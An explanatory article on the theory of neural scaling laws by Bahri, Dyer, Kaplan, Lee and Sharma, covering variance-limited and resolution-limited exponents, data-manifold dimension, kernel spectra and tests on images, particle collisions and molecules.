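# Variance-limited and resolution-limited scaling: the theory of Bahri, Dyer, Kaplan, Lee and Sharma

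## The four scaling regimes, and why two of them follow a 1/x law

A neural scaling law is a formula that relates the error of a trained neural network to the resources behind it, chiefly the number of training examples and the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network, which training sets). The error in question is usually the test loss: a trained model's average error on new data from the same source as its training data. For many kinds of network and dataset the test loss follows a power law. Written for data, it reads

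L(D) = L(∞) + c / D^α

where D is the dataset size, c is a constant and α is the scaling exponent. The first term is the level that the loss approaches as the data become unlimited. If the model is unlimited as well, that level is the irreducible loss, the error that remains however large the model and dataset become. Even a perfect model of a coin cannot call the next toss.

The smaller the exponent α, the more data each improvement takes. Halving the second term, the reducible part of the loss, takes 2^(1/α) times as much data: twice as much at α = 1, four times as much at α = 0.5, and 1,024 times as much at α = 0.1. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and measured exponents below 0.1 for both data and parameters.

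Those were measurements without a theory. In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) set out to explain why power laws emerge and which features of the data and the model determine the exponents. Yasaman Bahri, Ethan Dyer and Jaehoon Lee worked at Google, and Jared Kaplan and Utkarsh Sharma at Johns Hopkins University. Kaplan had also co-led the previous year's language-model measurements. A later version of the paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2024.

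### Four regimes

Let L(D, P) be the test loss of a model with P parameters trained on D examples, averaged over random draws of the training set and of the initial parameter values. There are four scaling regimes, because either D or P can grow while the other is fixed at a finite value or is so large that it is effectively infinite.

| Regime | The other resource | What grows | Predicted exponent |
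|---|---|---|---|
| Variance-limited, data | P fixed, far fewer parameters than examples | D | α_D = 1 |
| Variance-limited, parameters | D fixed, network much wider than D | Width, and with it P | α_W = 1 in width; α_P = 1/2 for deep networks, 1 for linear models |
| Resolution-limited, data | P effectively infinite | D | α_D depends on the data, usually between 0 and 1 |
| Resolution-limited, parameters | D effectively infinite | P | α_P depends on the data, usually between 0 and 1 |

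In the resolution-limited rows, the scarce resource limits how finely the model can represent its target, and the exponent is smaller when the data vary in more independent directions. The variance-limited rows have the same exponent for every dataset and architecture, for a statistical reason.

The exponent of 1 applies only to the gap between the loss and a floor set by the fixed resource. Suppose a small network would reach a test loss of 0.50 with unlimited data, and reaches 0.60 with 10,000 examples. The 1/D law predicts a loss of 0.55 with 20,000 examples and 0.51 with 100,000. Only adding parameters can take the loss below 0.50, and the floor falls at the slower, resolution-limited rate.

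The first and last rows of the table thus describe the same small network on the same large dataset, once as data are added and once as parameters are added. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) stresses this point for linear models. It argues that the two kinds of scaling, though still called "regimes", are not separate, because in any setting the bottleneck resource has a resolution-limited exponent and the other resource has a variance-limited one.

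There is less dispute that resolution-limited scaling matters more in practice. Bahri and colleagues say real training runs are closer to the resolution-limited case. The 2024 review *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* says the variance-limited case has limited relevance as long as developers keep increasing data and parameters together, though a shortage of training data could change that.

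### Why the gap closes as 1/D

Suppose a network with a fixed number of parameters and a fixed starting point is trained by full-batch gradient descent, which computes every step from the whole training set. For any setting of the parameters, the training loss is an average over D randomly drawn examples, and the population loss is the average over the entire source. The two differ by a random error δ, which has mean zero across possible training sets. Its variance is v/D, where v is the variance of the loss on a single example, so its typical size is proportional to 1/√D. Its higher moments shrink at least as fast as 1/D².

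The gradients that drive training carry an error of the same kind. If training is smooth, in the sense that a slight change in the gradients changes the final parameters only slightly and in a regular way, then the final test loss has an expansion in that error:

test loss − its infinite-data value = a·δ + b·δ² + smaller terms

The coefficients a and b depend on the network and the source of the data, but not on the particular sample. With many parameters, δ and a are vectors and b is a matrix, but the argument is the same. When we average over training sets, the first-order term vanishes because δ has mean zero. The second-order term remains because δ² is never negative. Its average is the variance, v/D, so the expected gap is bv/D. This is a power law with exponent 1, and the type of data and the network design affect only the constants.

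Rohin Shah spells out most of these steps in the Alignment Newsletter's *Theoretical models that predict scaling laws*. The original paper is terser and describes the final parameters as their infinite-data values plus a term proportional to 1/D, which is right for the average over samples. In a single run, the parameters typically differ from those values by a much larger amount, of order 1/√D. If training stops before the population loss reaches a minimum, so that a is not zero, the loss in that run can also be off by order 1/√D. Seeing the clean 1/D law in an experiment therefore requires averaging over training runs on many samples.

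The simplest example is estimating a mean. A source emits numbers with mean μ and variance σ², and a one-parameter model predicts that every new number will be m. Its expected squared error is σ² + (m − μ)², where the σ² term is irreducible. Training on D numbers sets m to the sample mean, whose average squared distance from μ is σ²/D. The expected test loss is therefore σ² + σ²/D, which is 1 per cent above the irreducible loss with 100 examples and half a per cent above it with 200. For a model that estimates P such means, the total excess loss is Pσ²/D, so the size of the model changes the constant but not the exponent of D.

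The same calculation works for linear models with squared error, without any assumption about smooth training, because their best parameters have an explicit formula. That formula depends on the sample through a table of average products of features. Bahri and colleagues write the table as its true value plus an error, and find that the error averages to zero, its second moment is proportional to 1/D, and all its higher moments are of order 1/D² or smaller. The result is a term proportional to 1/D, with a cumbersome coefficient that averages over products of four features.

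For deep networks, the law rests on two assumptions. The first is that the optimisation is smooth. The second is that the law still holds when each gradient is computed from a small random batch of examples, which adds noise. Bahri and colleagues do not prove this, but they expect the law to hold on average as long as the batch size and similar settings stay fixed while D grows. Kaplan and colleagues were more cautious about this a year earlier. Their formula for the joint effect of data and parameters assumed a 1/D expansion, and they called this principle "more speculative" than their others because finite batches and imperfect optimisation might add variance much larger than the 1/D term.

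### The same argument for width

The width w of a network is the number of neurons in each of its hidden layers. Each neuron starts with random weights, and the next layer adds up the contributions of all w neurons. The wider the layer, the more that sum behaves like an average over many random draws, so width has the same role here as dataset size had before. Earlier theory had shown that an infinitely wide network, trained by gradient descent with small steps, behaves as a linear model. The predictions of a finite-width network vary around that limit from one random start to another, with a variance proportional to 1/w. The test loss is a smooth function of the predictions, so its average differs from the infinite-width value by a term proportional to 1/w.

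With squared error, a trained network's prediction can be written as the average prediction over all random starts plus a deviation. When the error is squared and averaged over those starts, the cross term vanishes, and the mean squared deviation adds to the loss of the average prediction.

Geiger, Jacot and colleagues had already used this reasoning in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* (2019). They extended it to classification by arguing that small random shifts of the boundary between two classes also raise the error quadratically. They trained networks on 10,000 images to tell odd from even handwritten digits, and found that the test error fell towards a plateau of about 5.4 per cent as the networks grew, consistent with the prediction. Averaging the outputs of 20 networks with different random starts made the error almost flat in network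 size. This is good evidence that variation between starts caused the error above the plateau, since averaging mainly removes that variation. The description fails near the size at which a network can only just fit its training data, where the variation appears to diverge.

Converting width into parameters explains the two exponents in the second row of the table. Connecting one layer of w neurons to the next takes w² weights, so at fixed depth the parameter count P grows as w², and a gap that falls as 1/w falls as 1/√P. Halving the gap in a deep network therefore takes four times as many parameters. A linear model with randomly chosen features has one parameter per feature, so P parameters correspond to P random draws, and the gap falls as 1/P.

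*Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) fits an exponent of about 1 in the number of parameters for a family of chemistry models, and therefore classes them as variance-limited and wide enough to behave as linear models. But a deep network that trains as a linear model still has fluctuations of order 1/width, so the theory predicts an exponent of 1/2 in parameters, not 1. A 1/width term can also have a different cause. In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Liu derives one for language models from superposition, in which a layer holds more features than it has dimensions and the features interfere with one another. In an invited talk, *Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks*, Bahri classifies the regimes by the mechanism behind the scaling, and a fitted exponent is only indirect evidence of that mechanism.

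### Two experiments

To test the 1/D law, Bahri and colleagues needed networks with far fewer parameters than training examples, so they used very small ones. Most had three layers of width 8, and one was a convolutional network with 8 channels. They shrank the images for the fully connected networks to keep the total near 1,000 parameters. They trained on subsets of standard image collections (handwritten digits, clothing, and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) with full-batch gradient descent, and averaged each point over 20 random subsets. The gap to the limiting loss fell approximately as 1/D across datasets, architectures and loss functions. As far as they knew, nobody had shown this before for deep networks on realistic data.

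The width experiment reversed the balance between data and network size, using only 100 training examples and networks with two hidden layers of 64 to 11,585 neurons. Training ran for 100 to 500 full-batch steps at a small learning rate, and each point was an average over 50 random initialisations. The exponent was again close to 1.

The plot for this second result does not measure the whole gap between the finite-width and infinite-width losses. Nobody can train an infinitely wide network directly, so for every initialisation the experimenters also trained a linearised copy of the same finite network, in which the output depends on the parameters only to first order, and subtracted its test loss as a stand-in for the infinite-width value. But the copy also has finite width, and its loss exceeds the infinite-width loss by an amount of order 1/w. Subtracting it therefore removed part of the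 gap as well as the infinite-width loss. The remainder still fell as 1/w, as expected if the whole gap and the part removed both do.

Both experiments also meet the derivation's assumptions of full batches, small steps and, in the second case, short training. They confirm the exponent where the argument is strongest, but do not test it for finite batches. *Loop Corrections in Random Feature Models* (2026) provides a narrower check of the width argument, measuring exponents between −1.012 and −1.017 for the finite-width corrections to training error, test error and the gap between them. Since the formulas for those corrections already contain a factor of 1/width, the paper also measures the random fluctuation of the kernel (the function that measures how similar two inputs are) before putting it into any formula. The mean square of this fluctuation, multiplied by the width, stayed almost constant,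 which confirms the variance step of the argument directly.

### When finite width starts to matter

The 1/w law says how the gap closes at a given dataset size. It does not say how much data a network of given width can use before the gap becomes a problem. Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022), in *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks in the Lazy and Rich Regimes*, took up that question with networks learning polynomials. They trained 400 networks for each setting, from 20 random training sets and 20 random starts, and defined the onset as the dataset size at which scatter between starts accounts for half of the test error. (This is a stricter use of "variance-limited" than in the table, where the scatter need only govern how the gap shrinks.)

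The onset grew only as the square root of the width, so a network a hundred times wider could use ten times as much data before scatter dominated. This is because, for this task, the error of the infinitely wide network falls as 1/D², where D is the amount of data, while scatter contributes roughly 1/w at width w, regardless of D. The two are equal when D is about √w. If the infinite-width error falls more slowly, as 1/D^β with β below 2, then the onset comes later, at about w^(1/β). Atanasov and colleagues expect this for realistic tasks but did not measure it as a general law. Averaging several networks and strengthening feature learning both delayed the onset. In feature learning, the network changes its internal features during training instead of only reweighting its initial ones.

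Averaging does not always remove the disadvantage of narrow networks. In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) trained networks of many widths on fresh data, using a parameterisation that lets networks learn features even at infinite width. On an easy image task, a width of 128 was enough to match much wider networks for a full pass through 5 million images. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it took about 512, and on Wikipedia text about 4,000. Narrower networks matched wider ones early in training but later did worse, and longer training required greater width to match them. A single wide network still did better than many narrow ones averaged together. Narrow networks therefore have a systematic deficit as well as scatter, and on the harder tasks this deficit, which Vyas and colleagues call the bias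 of narrower width, was much larger than the scatter. The 2019 digit experiment, where averaging 20 networks removed nearly all the excess, looks in hindsight like an easy case.

Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, reproduce this pattern in a linear model that they can solve at every moment of training. The model learns the components of its target from strongest to weakest. Early in training, it learns components that small and large models can both represent, so a small model is a noisier copy of a large one, and the gap between them falls as 1/size. Eventually the small model has learned all the components it can represent, and neither longer training nor averaging can supply the rest. In one simulation, the exponent was 1 early in training and 0.5 at the end, and the same change occurred when they varied dataset size instead of model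 size.

Real networks trained for a long time also show exponents below 1 in width. Bordelon and colleagues fit 0.81 for an image network and 0.76 for a language model. Their linear model does not predict these values because it leaves out feature learning, which substantially changed the scaling in their own tests. It does account for the change in exponent during training. The 1/width law holds while the network has more capacity than training has used so far. Once capacity limits performance, the exponent takes its resolution-limited value, which depends on the task.

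## Networks that interpolate a smooth function: the exponent from the dimension of the data

To predict the resolution-limited exponent, Bahri and colleagues assume that the inputs lie on a data manifold, a surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it. For example, a photograph of a cup on a turntable has thousands of pixel values, but if only the cup's angle and the lamp's brightness vary, the photographs lie on a two-dimensional surface. The intrinsic dimension d is the number of independent directions in which one can move along the surface.

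The derivation considers a simple case in which training and test inputs come from the same manifold with uniform density, and the correct output is a smooth, noiseless function of the input. The network has far more parameters than there are training examples, and it interpolates the examples, meaning that its output is exactly right at every training point. The test loss then depends on how large the network's error can be between those points.

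### The bound

If a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 is cut into D equal cells, one for each training point, each cell has volume 1/D and sides of length D^(-1/d). When the training points are random rather than on a grid, the average distance from a test point to its nearest training point shrinks at the same rate. Halving that distance takes twice as much data in one dimension and 1,024 times as much in ten.

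Theorem 1 converts this spacing into a limit on the loss. It uses the Lipschitz condition, which caps how steep a function can be: with Lipschitz constant K, the output changes by at most K times the distance moved. Let r be the distance from a test point to the nearest training point, where network and target agree. Over that distance the network's output changes by at most K_f·r and the target by at most K_F·r, so at the test point they differ by at most (K_f + K_F)·r. If the loss is zero for a perfect prediction and is itself Lipschitz with constant K_L, then

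L(D) ≤ K_L (K_f + K_F) × (average r), which is of order D^(-1/d).

The theorem's upper limit on the loss gives a lower limit on the exponent, so α_D is guaranteed to be at least 1/d. This guarantee holds only if K_f, a property of the trained network, does not grow as data are added. The guarantee is therefore weak for a network that fits every training point but swings wildly between them.

### The estimate

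A guarantee of 1/d is pessimistic, because a smooth loss is flat around its minimum and small errors cost very little. Bahri and colleagues therefore expand the loss at a test point in powers of its distance r from the nearest training point:

loss = a·r^n + higher powers of r

There is no constant term, since the loss vanishes at the training point, and no linear term, since the loss is at its minimum there. That leaves n of at least 2. With squared error, for example, a prediction error proportional to r gives a loss proportional to r². If the network also gets the slope of the target right, the prediction error is only of order r², and the loss is of order r⁴. Many networks can do this because they consist of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. Such a network computes a function made of linear pieces. For an accurate piecewise linear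 fit n is therefore at least 4, and substituting D^(-1/d) for r gives

L(D) ∝ D^(-n/d), or α_D = n/d, with 4/d as the standard case.

Bahri and colleagues prove the bound but only "expect" the estimate to hold for generic functions. The expansion assumes that the network and the target both have Taylor series, but a ReLU network has none where its linear pieces meet.

If d = 8 and n = 4, halving the spacing takes 2⁸ = 256 times as much data. The loss scales as the fourth power of the spacing, so it falls 16-fold. Since 16 is the square root of 256, α_D is 0.5. If d is 40 instead, α_D is 0.1, and the same 16-fold improvement takes about a trillion times as much data.

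At d = 4 the exponent is 1, as in the variance-limited regime, so a measured exponent of 1 is not enough to identify the regime. One also has to check whether the exponent changes between datasets and whether the loss is approaching a floor set by the other resource.

### The same argument for parameters

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, had already derived the exponent 4/d for parameters. They approximate a function on a d-dimensional cube by cutting the cube into small cubes of side s and giving each a constant value, which takes P = s^(-d) numbers. Within a small cube the target varies by an amount proportional to s, so the squared error is proportional to s², or P^(-2/d). If each small cube gets a linear function instead, the error shrinks to order s² and the squared error to s⁴, or P^(-4/d). The exponent is the same for cross-entropy,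 the usual loss for classifiers and language models, because small errors also raise it quadratically above its minimum.

Sharma and Kaplan call the step from cubes to neural networks conjectural. A ReLU network can have many more linear pieces than parameters, but it cannot adjust them independently, so Sharma and Kaplan take P as the number of regions the network can really fit.

Theorem 2 in the later paper obtains the weaker bound P^(-1/d) by reusing the proof of Theorem 1. It assumes that the network matches the target at P randomly chosen points of an unlimited training set, and the proof then uses distances to those points. The theorem does not show that training a network with P parameters will produce this match.

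Like the theorems, the estimate of 4/d can be too low. Suppose the target has eight inputs and is the sum of two functions, one depending on the first four inputs and the other on the last four. A network can learn each function with a separate sub-network, so the exponent is 4/4 = 1 instead of 4/8 = 0.5. Sharma and Kaplan confirmed in experiments that the largest component sets the exponent in such cases, so they write their prediction as α_P ≳ 4/d.

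### Tests on artificial data and on images

The cleanest test is a teacher-student experiment, in which one network generates the labels and a second learns to reproduce them. The experimenter sets d by choosing the number of inputs to the teacher. Bahri and colleagues used teachers with two hidden layers of 96 neurons, students twice as wide, and inputs spread uniformly over cubes of 2 to 9 dimensions. Averaged over eight random seeds, the data exponents were close to 4/d. The parameter exponents were also close to 4/d, as Sharma and Kaplan had found for teachers with 2 to 19 inputs. This is strong support for the formula, though under ideal conditions, with uniform inputs, no noise, and a target produced by another neural network.

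Experimenters do not choose d for natural data, so they have to estimate it. Sharma and Kaplan compare each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The second distance is often much larger than the first when d is small, but almost equal to it when d is large. If the points are locally uniform, the probability that the ratio of the second distance to the first exceeds μ is μ^(-d), so d can be estimated from the observed ratios. They apply the method to the activations in a trained network's last hidden layer. In the teacher-student experiments, the estimated d agreed almost exactly with 4/α_P.

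Image classifiers gave a murkier answer. Bahri and colleagues trained small convolutional networks and Wide ResNets, a larger image architecture, on standard collections of photographs, digits and clothing. They compared 4/α_D with the measured dimension and called the relation "less clear". Part of the trouble may lie in the measurement. Sharma and Kaplan point out that a network may not compress all its data onto the manifold in any single layer, and that some architectures may superimpose several manifolds, which would make the measured dimension too high. (Language models show a larger discrepancy in the same direction.)

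Two further experiments tested how the exponent α_D responds to changes in the data, without measuring the data's dimension. In the first, Bahri and colleagues merged the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into broader categories. The loss depended on the number of categories, but α_D did not visibly change. In the second, they added random noise to CIFAR-10 images, and α_D changed markedly. They infer that the networks mainly learn the manifold of the inputs, whatever the classification task, and suggest that this may be why features learned for one task are useful for others.

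The first result matches the n/d prediction, since merging labels changes neither the inputs nor the smoothness of the fit. But this is a mild test, because the broad categories are unions of the old classes, so the new task is closely related to the old one, and Sharma and Kaplan had defined the data manifold as depending on the task as well as the dataset. The noise result also fits, because noise pushes images off their original surface in every pixel direction. But noise also makes the images harder to classify, and the higher irreducible loss can flatten a curve without any change in dimension.

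The architecture also affected the exponent, but less than the inputs did. On CIFAR-10, α_D rose with network width until it levelled off, and depth had a smaller effect. This is consistent with the theory if the narrower networks were not effectively infinite.

### A counterexample in one dimension

If the formula holds for eight dimensions, it should also hold for one. In *A Neural Scaling Law from Lottery Ticket Ensembling*, Liu and Tegmark (2023) trained networks to compute y = x² from a single number x. With d = 1, the predicted exponent is 4. The networks had one hidden layer of 10 to 50 neurons, so P was proportional to width, and the loss at each width was the median over 1,000 random starts. For ReLU networks, the exponent started at 4 but soon fell to 1 as width increased. For networks with SiLU units, a smoothed version of ReLU, it was 1 throughout.

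They explain this by proposing that a wide network contains many small sub-networks, which they call lottery tickets, that can each approximate the target function alone. For x², a good ticket is a pair of neurons with opposite input weights and the same bias. Together they compute a function symmetric about zero, and training can adjust it until its quadratic part matches x². The output layer then averages the tickets. The number of tickets grows with width, and if n tickets have independent errors, the squared error of their average is proportional to 1/n.

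Several observations support this. In a network of 10,000 SiLU neurons, the weights showed the expected mirror-image pattern. A network with two neurons did far better than an average of two one-neuron networks, but a network with 20 or 40 neurons did only as well as their theory predicts for an average of two networks half its size. So beyond a certain width, extra neurons added more copies without making them better. The derivation is less secure than the measurements because it assumes that the tickets have no error in common. In some of their other examples the loss levelled off, as it would if the tickets shared some error. A note in the abstract calls the theory "questionable" but says that the empirical results stand.

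The experiment does not contradict the theorems, which assume that the network matches its target at many points. But training does not always find the best approximation a network can represent. A single SiLU neuron can approximate x² arbitrarily closely, with a tiny input weight and an enormous output weight, but training does not reach that solution. It finds rougher approximations, whose errors average out in the same way as the fluctuations behind the 1/width law. The resulting 1/width term is easiest to see when d is small, because the resolution-limited term then falls so fast that the 1/width term soon dominates. It does not always appear at the sizes people train, since Sharma and Kaplan measured exponents near 4/d with as few as two inputs.

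### Particle collisions

Particle physics is a rare source of scientific data whose dimension is known in advance. The likelihood of each outcome of a collision depends on a quantity called the amplitude, which can be slow to calculate, so physicists train networks to approximate it. Each of the n_f outgoing particles has three components of momentum, and conservation of energy and momentum removes four degrees of freedom, so the dimension d is 3n_f − 4. The calculated amplitudes also contain almost no noise.

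Bahl, Bresó-Pla and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates*, measured data exponents for eleven kinds of collision. The table gives the ranges for their standard networks with 10,000 to 1 million parameters. The last column is the exponent times the dimension, which equals n in the theory.

| Outgoing particles | d | 4/d | Measured α_D | Implied n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.59–2.24 | 3.2–4.5 |
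| 3 | 5 | 0.8 | 1.22–1.93 | 6.1–9.6 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.93–1.03 | 7.5–8.2 |
| 5 | 11 | 0.36 | 0.77–0.79 | 8.4–8.7 |

The exponent falls as the dimension rises, as the theory predicts. With three or more outgoing particles, it is also well above 4/d, which Bahl and colleagues treat as a lower bound. They suggest that the networks capture some of the target's curvature around each training point as well as its slope, which would make n larger than 4. Collisions with two outgoing particles are the outliers, and the exponent for one of the two kinds they tested falls below the bound. The amplitudes for these collisions rise very steeply when particles leave almost along the beam, and a larger share of the data lies near these steep rises, where a locally linear fit is poor.

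In eight dimensions the exponents are close to 1, but the variance-limited regime does not explain this, because the exponent changes with the dimension d and the fitted floor is close to zero.

The theory's bound on the exponent gives a safe estimate, before any training, of how many examples a network needs, but two short training runs give a much better estimate. For collisions that produce two photons and two gluons (d = 8), Bahl and colleagues trained on 100 and then on 320 examples, which took less than four minutes on a graphics processor. The two losses gave an exponent of 0.94 and a forecast that 17,000 examples would bring the loss down to 0.001, which proved correct. With the bound of 0.5, the forecast would have been 560,000 examples.

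### Molecules

The theory can also be used in reverse, to estimate the unknown dimension of data from a measured exponent. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* does this for molecules. Its models, called MIST, are transformers (the architecture behind most language models) that learn to fill in missing pieces of text strings encoding molecules. Their scaling law comes from 138 training runs, with 0.4 million to 604 million parameters and 8 million to 2.5 billion molecules. The fitted exponents are 0.93 for parameters (95 per cent interval 0.77 to 1.09) and 0.54 for data (0.46 to 0.63). The paper interprets the parameter exponent as variance-limited and the data exponent as resolution-limited, and infers from the data exponent that the molecules lie on a manifold of at least 4/0.54, or about 7.4, dimensions.

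The dimension estimated for molecules is plausible only as a minimum, because it assumes n = 4. The same calculation for the photon-and-gluon collisions would give 4/0.94, or about 4.3, but the true dimension is 8. If n were 8 for molecules too, their dimension would be about 15.

The parameter exponent could be variance-limited, since the paper identifies data as the bottleneck and a variance-limited exponent describes scaling in the other resource. But for a deep network, the 1/width law implies an exponent of 0.5 in parameters, which is well outside the fitted interval. By MIST's formula for counting parameters, at fixed depth and layer proportions, the fitted exponent of 0.93 in parameters corresponds to about 1.9 in width, nearly twice the predicted 1. If depth grows along with width, the predicted exponent in parameters drops to 1/3 and the mismatch is worse.

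The models also fall outside the regime, which requires a network to be much wider than its number of training examples. The MIST networks in the scaling study were 128 to 2,048 neurons wide, and the number of molecules each trained on was thousands of times its width.

Treating both exponents as resolution-limited is also difficult, because they should then imply the same manifold dimension. With n = 4, the parameter exponent implies a dimension of 4.3 and the data exponent implies 7.4. Using a different n for each exponent could reconcile them, but Bahl and colleagues expect data exponents to exceed 4/d by more than parameter exponents do, and in MIST the parameter exponent is larger.

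The gap between the two headline exponents also depends on the fitted formula's correction terms for poorly chosen learning rates and layer shapes. Without those terms, the exponents are 0.84 and 0.75, and their intervals overlap widely, so a single resolution-limited exponent could describe both resources. However, the simpler formula predicts the losses less well, with an average error of 38.5 per cent against 29.1 per cent, so the evidence favours two different exponents. It does not favour the variance-limited explanation of the larger one, because even without the corrections the interval for parameters, 0.62 to 1.06, excludes the variance-limited value of 0.5.

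## Linear models: kernel spectra and the duality of data and parameters

The molecular fits could not determine whether data and parameters share one scaling exponent. For linear models, the question can be answered exactly because the test loss has an explicit formula. The answer is also relevant to neural networks, since a very wide network trained with small steps behaves like a linear model.

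### From a wide network to a kernel

In a wide network, each parameter contributes very little to the output. Training can therefore change the output a great deal while hardly moving any single parameter, and over such small moves the output responds almost proportionally:

output(x) ≈ initial output(x) + Σ_j (change in parameter j) × φ_j(x)

Here φ_j(x) is the derivative of the output with respect to parameter j at the start of training. These derivatives are complicated functions of x, but they stay fixed, so training only chooses their coefficients. The result is a linear model with one feature, φ_j, for each parameter. Under the standard scaling of the weights, the approximation becomes exact at infinite width. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, call this the lazy regime because the network's internal representations hardly change.

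The features form a table with a row for every possible input and a column for every feature. The kernel K(x, x′) is the dot product of the rows for x and x′, so it is large when the two inputs have similar features. The covariance matrix contains the dot products of pairs of columns. The kernel and the covariance matrix have the same non-zero eigenvalues, up to an overall scale. Each eigenvalue belongs to a mode, which is a pattern across the inputs, and measures how strongly the features vary along that pattern.

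A model needs only small coefficients to reproduce a mode with a large eigenvalue. Gradient descent from zero finds the smallest coefficients that fit the training data, so it fits the data with large-eigenvalue modes where it can and uses small-eigenvalue modes for the rest.

### A linear teacher and student

Bahri and colleagues set up a teacher-student experiment in which both models are linear. The teacher has a pool of S features, possibly infinitely many, and its output is

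F(x) = ω_1 F_1(x) + … + ω_S F_S(x)

where each weight ω comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/S. The student has P features, each a fixed combination of those in the pool. It starts with zero weights and minimises the squared error on D noiseless examples until it reaches the optimum.

All four scaling regimes appear in this model. With unlimited examples, the student's error L(P) comes from the part of the teacher's output that P features cannot express. With the whole pool of features but only D examples, the error L(D) comes from the part that the examples leave undetermined. The two resolution-limited laws describe how L(P) falls as P grows and how L(D) falls as D grows.

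The two variance-limited laws describe the gap between the loss and each of these floors. By the variance expansion described earlier, the gap above L(P) shrinks as 1/D when D is much larger than P, and the gap above L(D) shrinks as 1/P when P is much larger than D.

### The exponent from the spectrum

Suppose that the eigenvalues, in decreasing order, follow a power law:

λ_i = i^-(1+α_K)

The teacher's weights are spread evenly over the modes, so mode i contributes to the variance of the output in proportion to λ_i. D examples give D equations, which determine the teacher's output within a D-dimensional space of patterns. The loss adds up, over all modes, λ_i times the fraction of mode i that lies outside this space. No D-dimensional space can capture more variance than the D strongest modes contain. If the examples determine roughly those modes, what remains is the tail of the spectrum:

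L(D) ∝ Σ_(i>D) i^-(1+α_K) ≈ ∫_D^∞ x^-(1+α_K) dx = D^(-α_K) / α_K

So α_D = α_K. (Bahri and colleagues print the prefactor as α_K instead of 1/α_K, which does not affect the exponent.) With α_K = 0.5, the tail is about 0.2 after 100 modes and 0.1 after 400. The sum over all modes is about 2.6, so the first 100 account for 92 per cent of the variance.

A random sample of D points does not isolate exactly the top D modes. Bahri and colleagues justify assuming that it does for steep spectra, then remove that restriction with the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered materials. In the resulting formula, the student learns a fraction Dλ_i / (κ + Dλ_i) of mode i, where κ depends on D and on the spectrum. This fraction declines gradually with rank, but because κ falls as D^(-α_K), the changeover from learned to unlearned modes still occurs at a rank proportional to D. The exponent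 is therefore still α_K.

The replica method rests on an unproved analyticity assumption, but Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, derived the same exponent for a closely related model by summing diagrams, a technique from particle physics. They also derived the constant factor, which makes the loss about 1.9 times the tail sum at α_K = 0.5. This ratio approaches 1 for very flat spectra and grows for steep ones, because the small errors left on the D nearly learned modes add up to more than the tail. For steep spectra, the tail sum therefore gives the right exponent but a poor estimate of the loss.

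### Smoothness as well as dimension

If a kernel has t continuous derivatives on a d-dimensional data manifold, its eigenvalues fall at least as fast as i^-(1+t/d), a classic result which implies that α_K is at least t/d. Bahri and colleagues expect generic kernels to saturate this bound, so that α_K equals t/d.

They illustrate the bound with a torus, a d-dimensional space that wraps around in every direction, and a kernel that depends only on the difference between two inputs. The modes of such a kernel are waves. The number of waves with frequency up to f grows as f^d, so the i-th wave has a frequency of about i^(1/d). For the kernel to have t derivatives, the strength of its waves must fall at least as fast as f^-(d+t), and substituting i^(1/d) for f gives i^-(1+t/d). The counting is the same as for the small cubes in the interpolation argument, with t in place of n.

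The exponent therefore depends on the kernel's smoothness as well as the manifold's dimension. On an eight-dimensional manifold, a kernel that saturates the bound has α_K = 0.25 if it has two derivatives and 0.5 if it has four. A Gaussian kernel has infinitely many derivatives, and on a smooth, bounded manifold its eigenvalues fall faster than any power law, so no finite α_K describes them.

For natural data, the power law is usually assumed or measured. *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data* (2025) notes that explicitly calculating the spectrum for a given kernel and data distribution is generally very hard, and that such results are rare. Learning theorists often define an effective dimension from the eigenvalues instead of the geometry, a definition that *On the Intrinsic Dimensions of Data in Kernel Learning* (2026) traces to work from 2002. The effective dimension is roughly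 the number of modes strong enough to matter at a given level of regularisation (a penalty on large weights). It depends on both the surface the data lie on and how they are distributed.

Maloney and colleagues found that the covariance eigenvalues of raw CIFAR-10 images and of embedded Wikipedia text follow an approximate power law from about the tenth eigenvalue onwards, for a few orders of magnitude. The power law ends at the number of examples or the number of input dimensions, whichever is smaller. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 input dimensions, so a linear model on raw pixels can learn at most 3,072 modes, however many images it sees. Using a random matrix to map the pixels to more dimensions adds only zero eigenvalues. Applying a ReLU after the matrix extends the power law, and Maloney and colleagues conclude that this is an essential role of nonlinear features in scaling laws.

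### Exchanging data and features

The tail argument works equally well for parameters, with P features in place of D examples, so α_P = α_K too. The exact formulas show why:

L(P) = (1/2S) Tr[C − C Πᵀ (Π C Πᵀ)⁻¹ Π C]

L(D) = ½ E_x[K(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ K_D⁻¹ k(x)]

C is the covariance matrix of the pool, and Π is the matrix that produces the student's P features from the pool. K_D holds the kernel values between pairs of training points, and k(x) holds those between a test point x and each training point. The formulas for L(P) and L(D) both start from the total variance and subtract the part that a subset accounts for. In a table with a row for each input and a column for each feature, L(P) uses only some of the columns and L(D) only some of the rows, so transposing the table exchanges the two.

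The duality is that one loss formula becomes the other if we swap the projection onto features with the projection onto training points, and the sum over the pool with the average over inputs. It applies to the full formula for L(D, P) as well as to its limits. It also relates two forms of double descent, one from adding features to a fixed dataset and the other from adding examples to a fixed model. In both, the test loss rises to a peak when P is close to D and then falls again.

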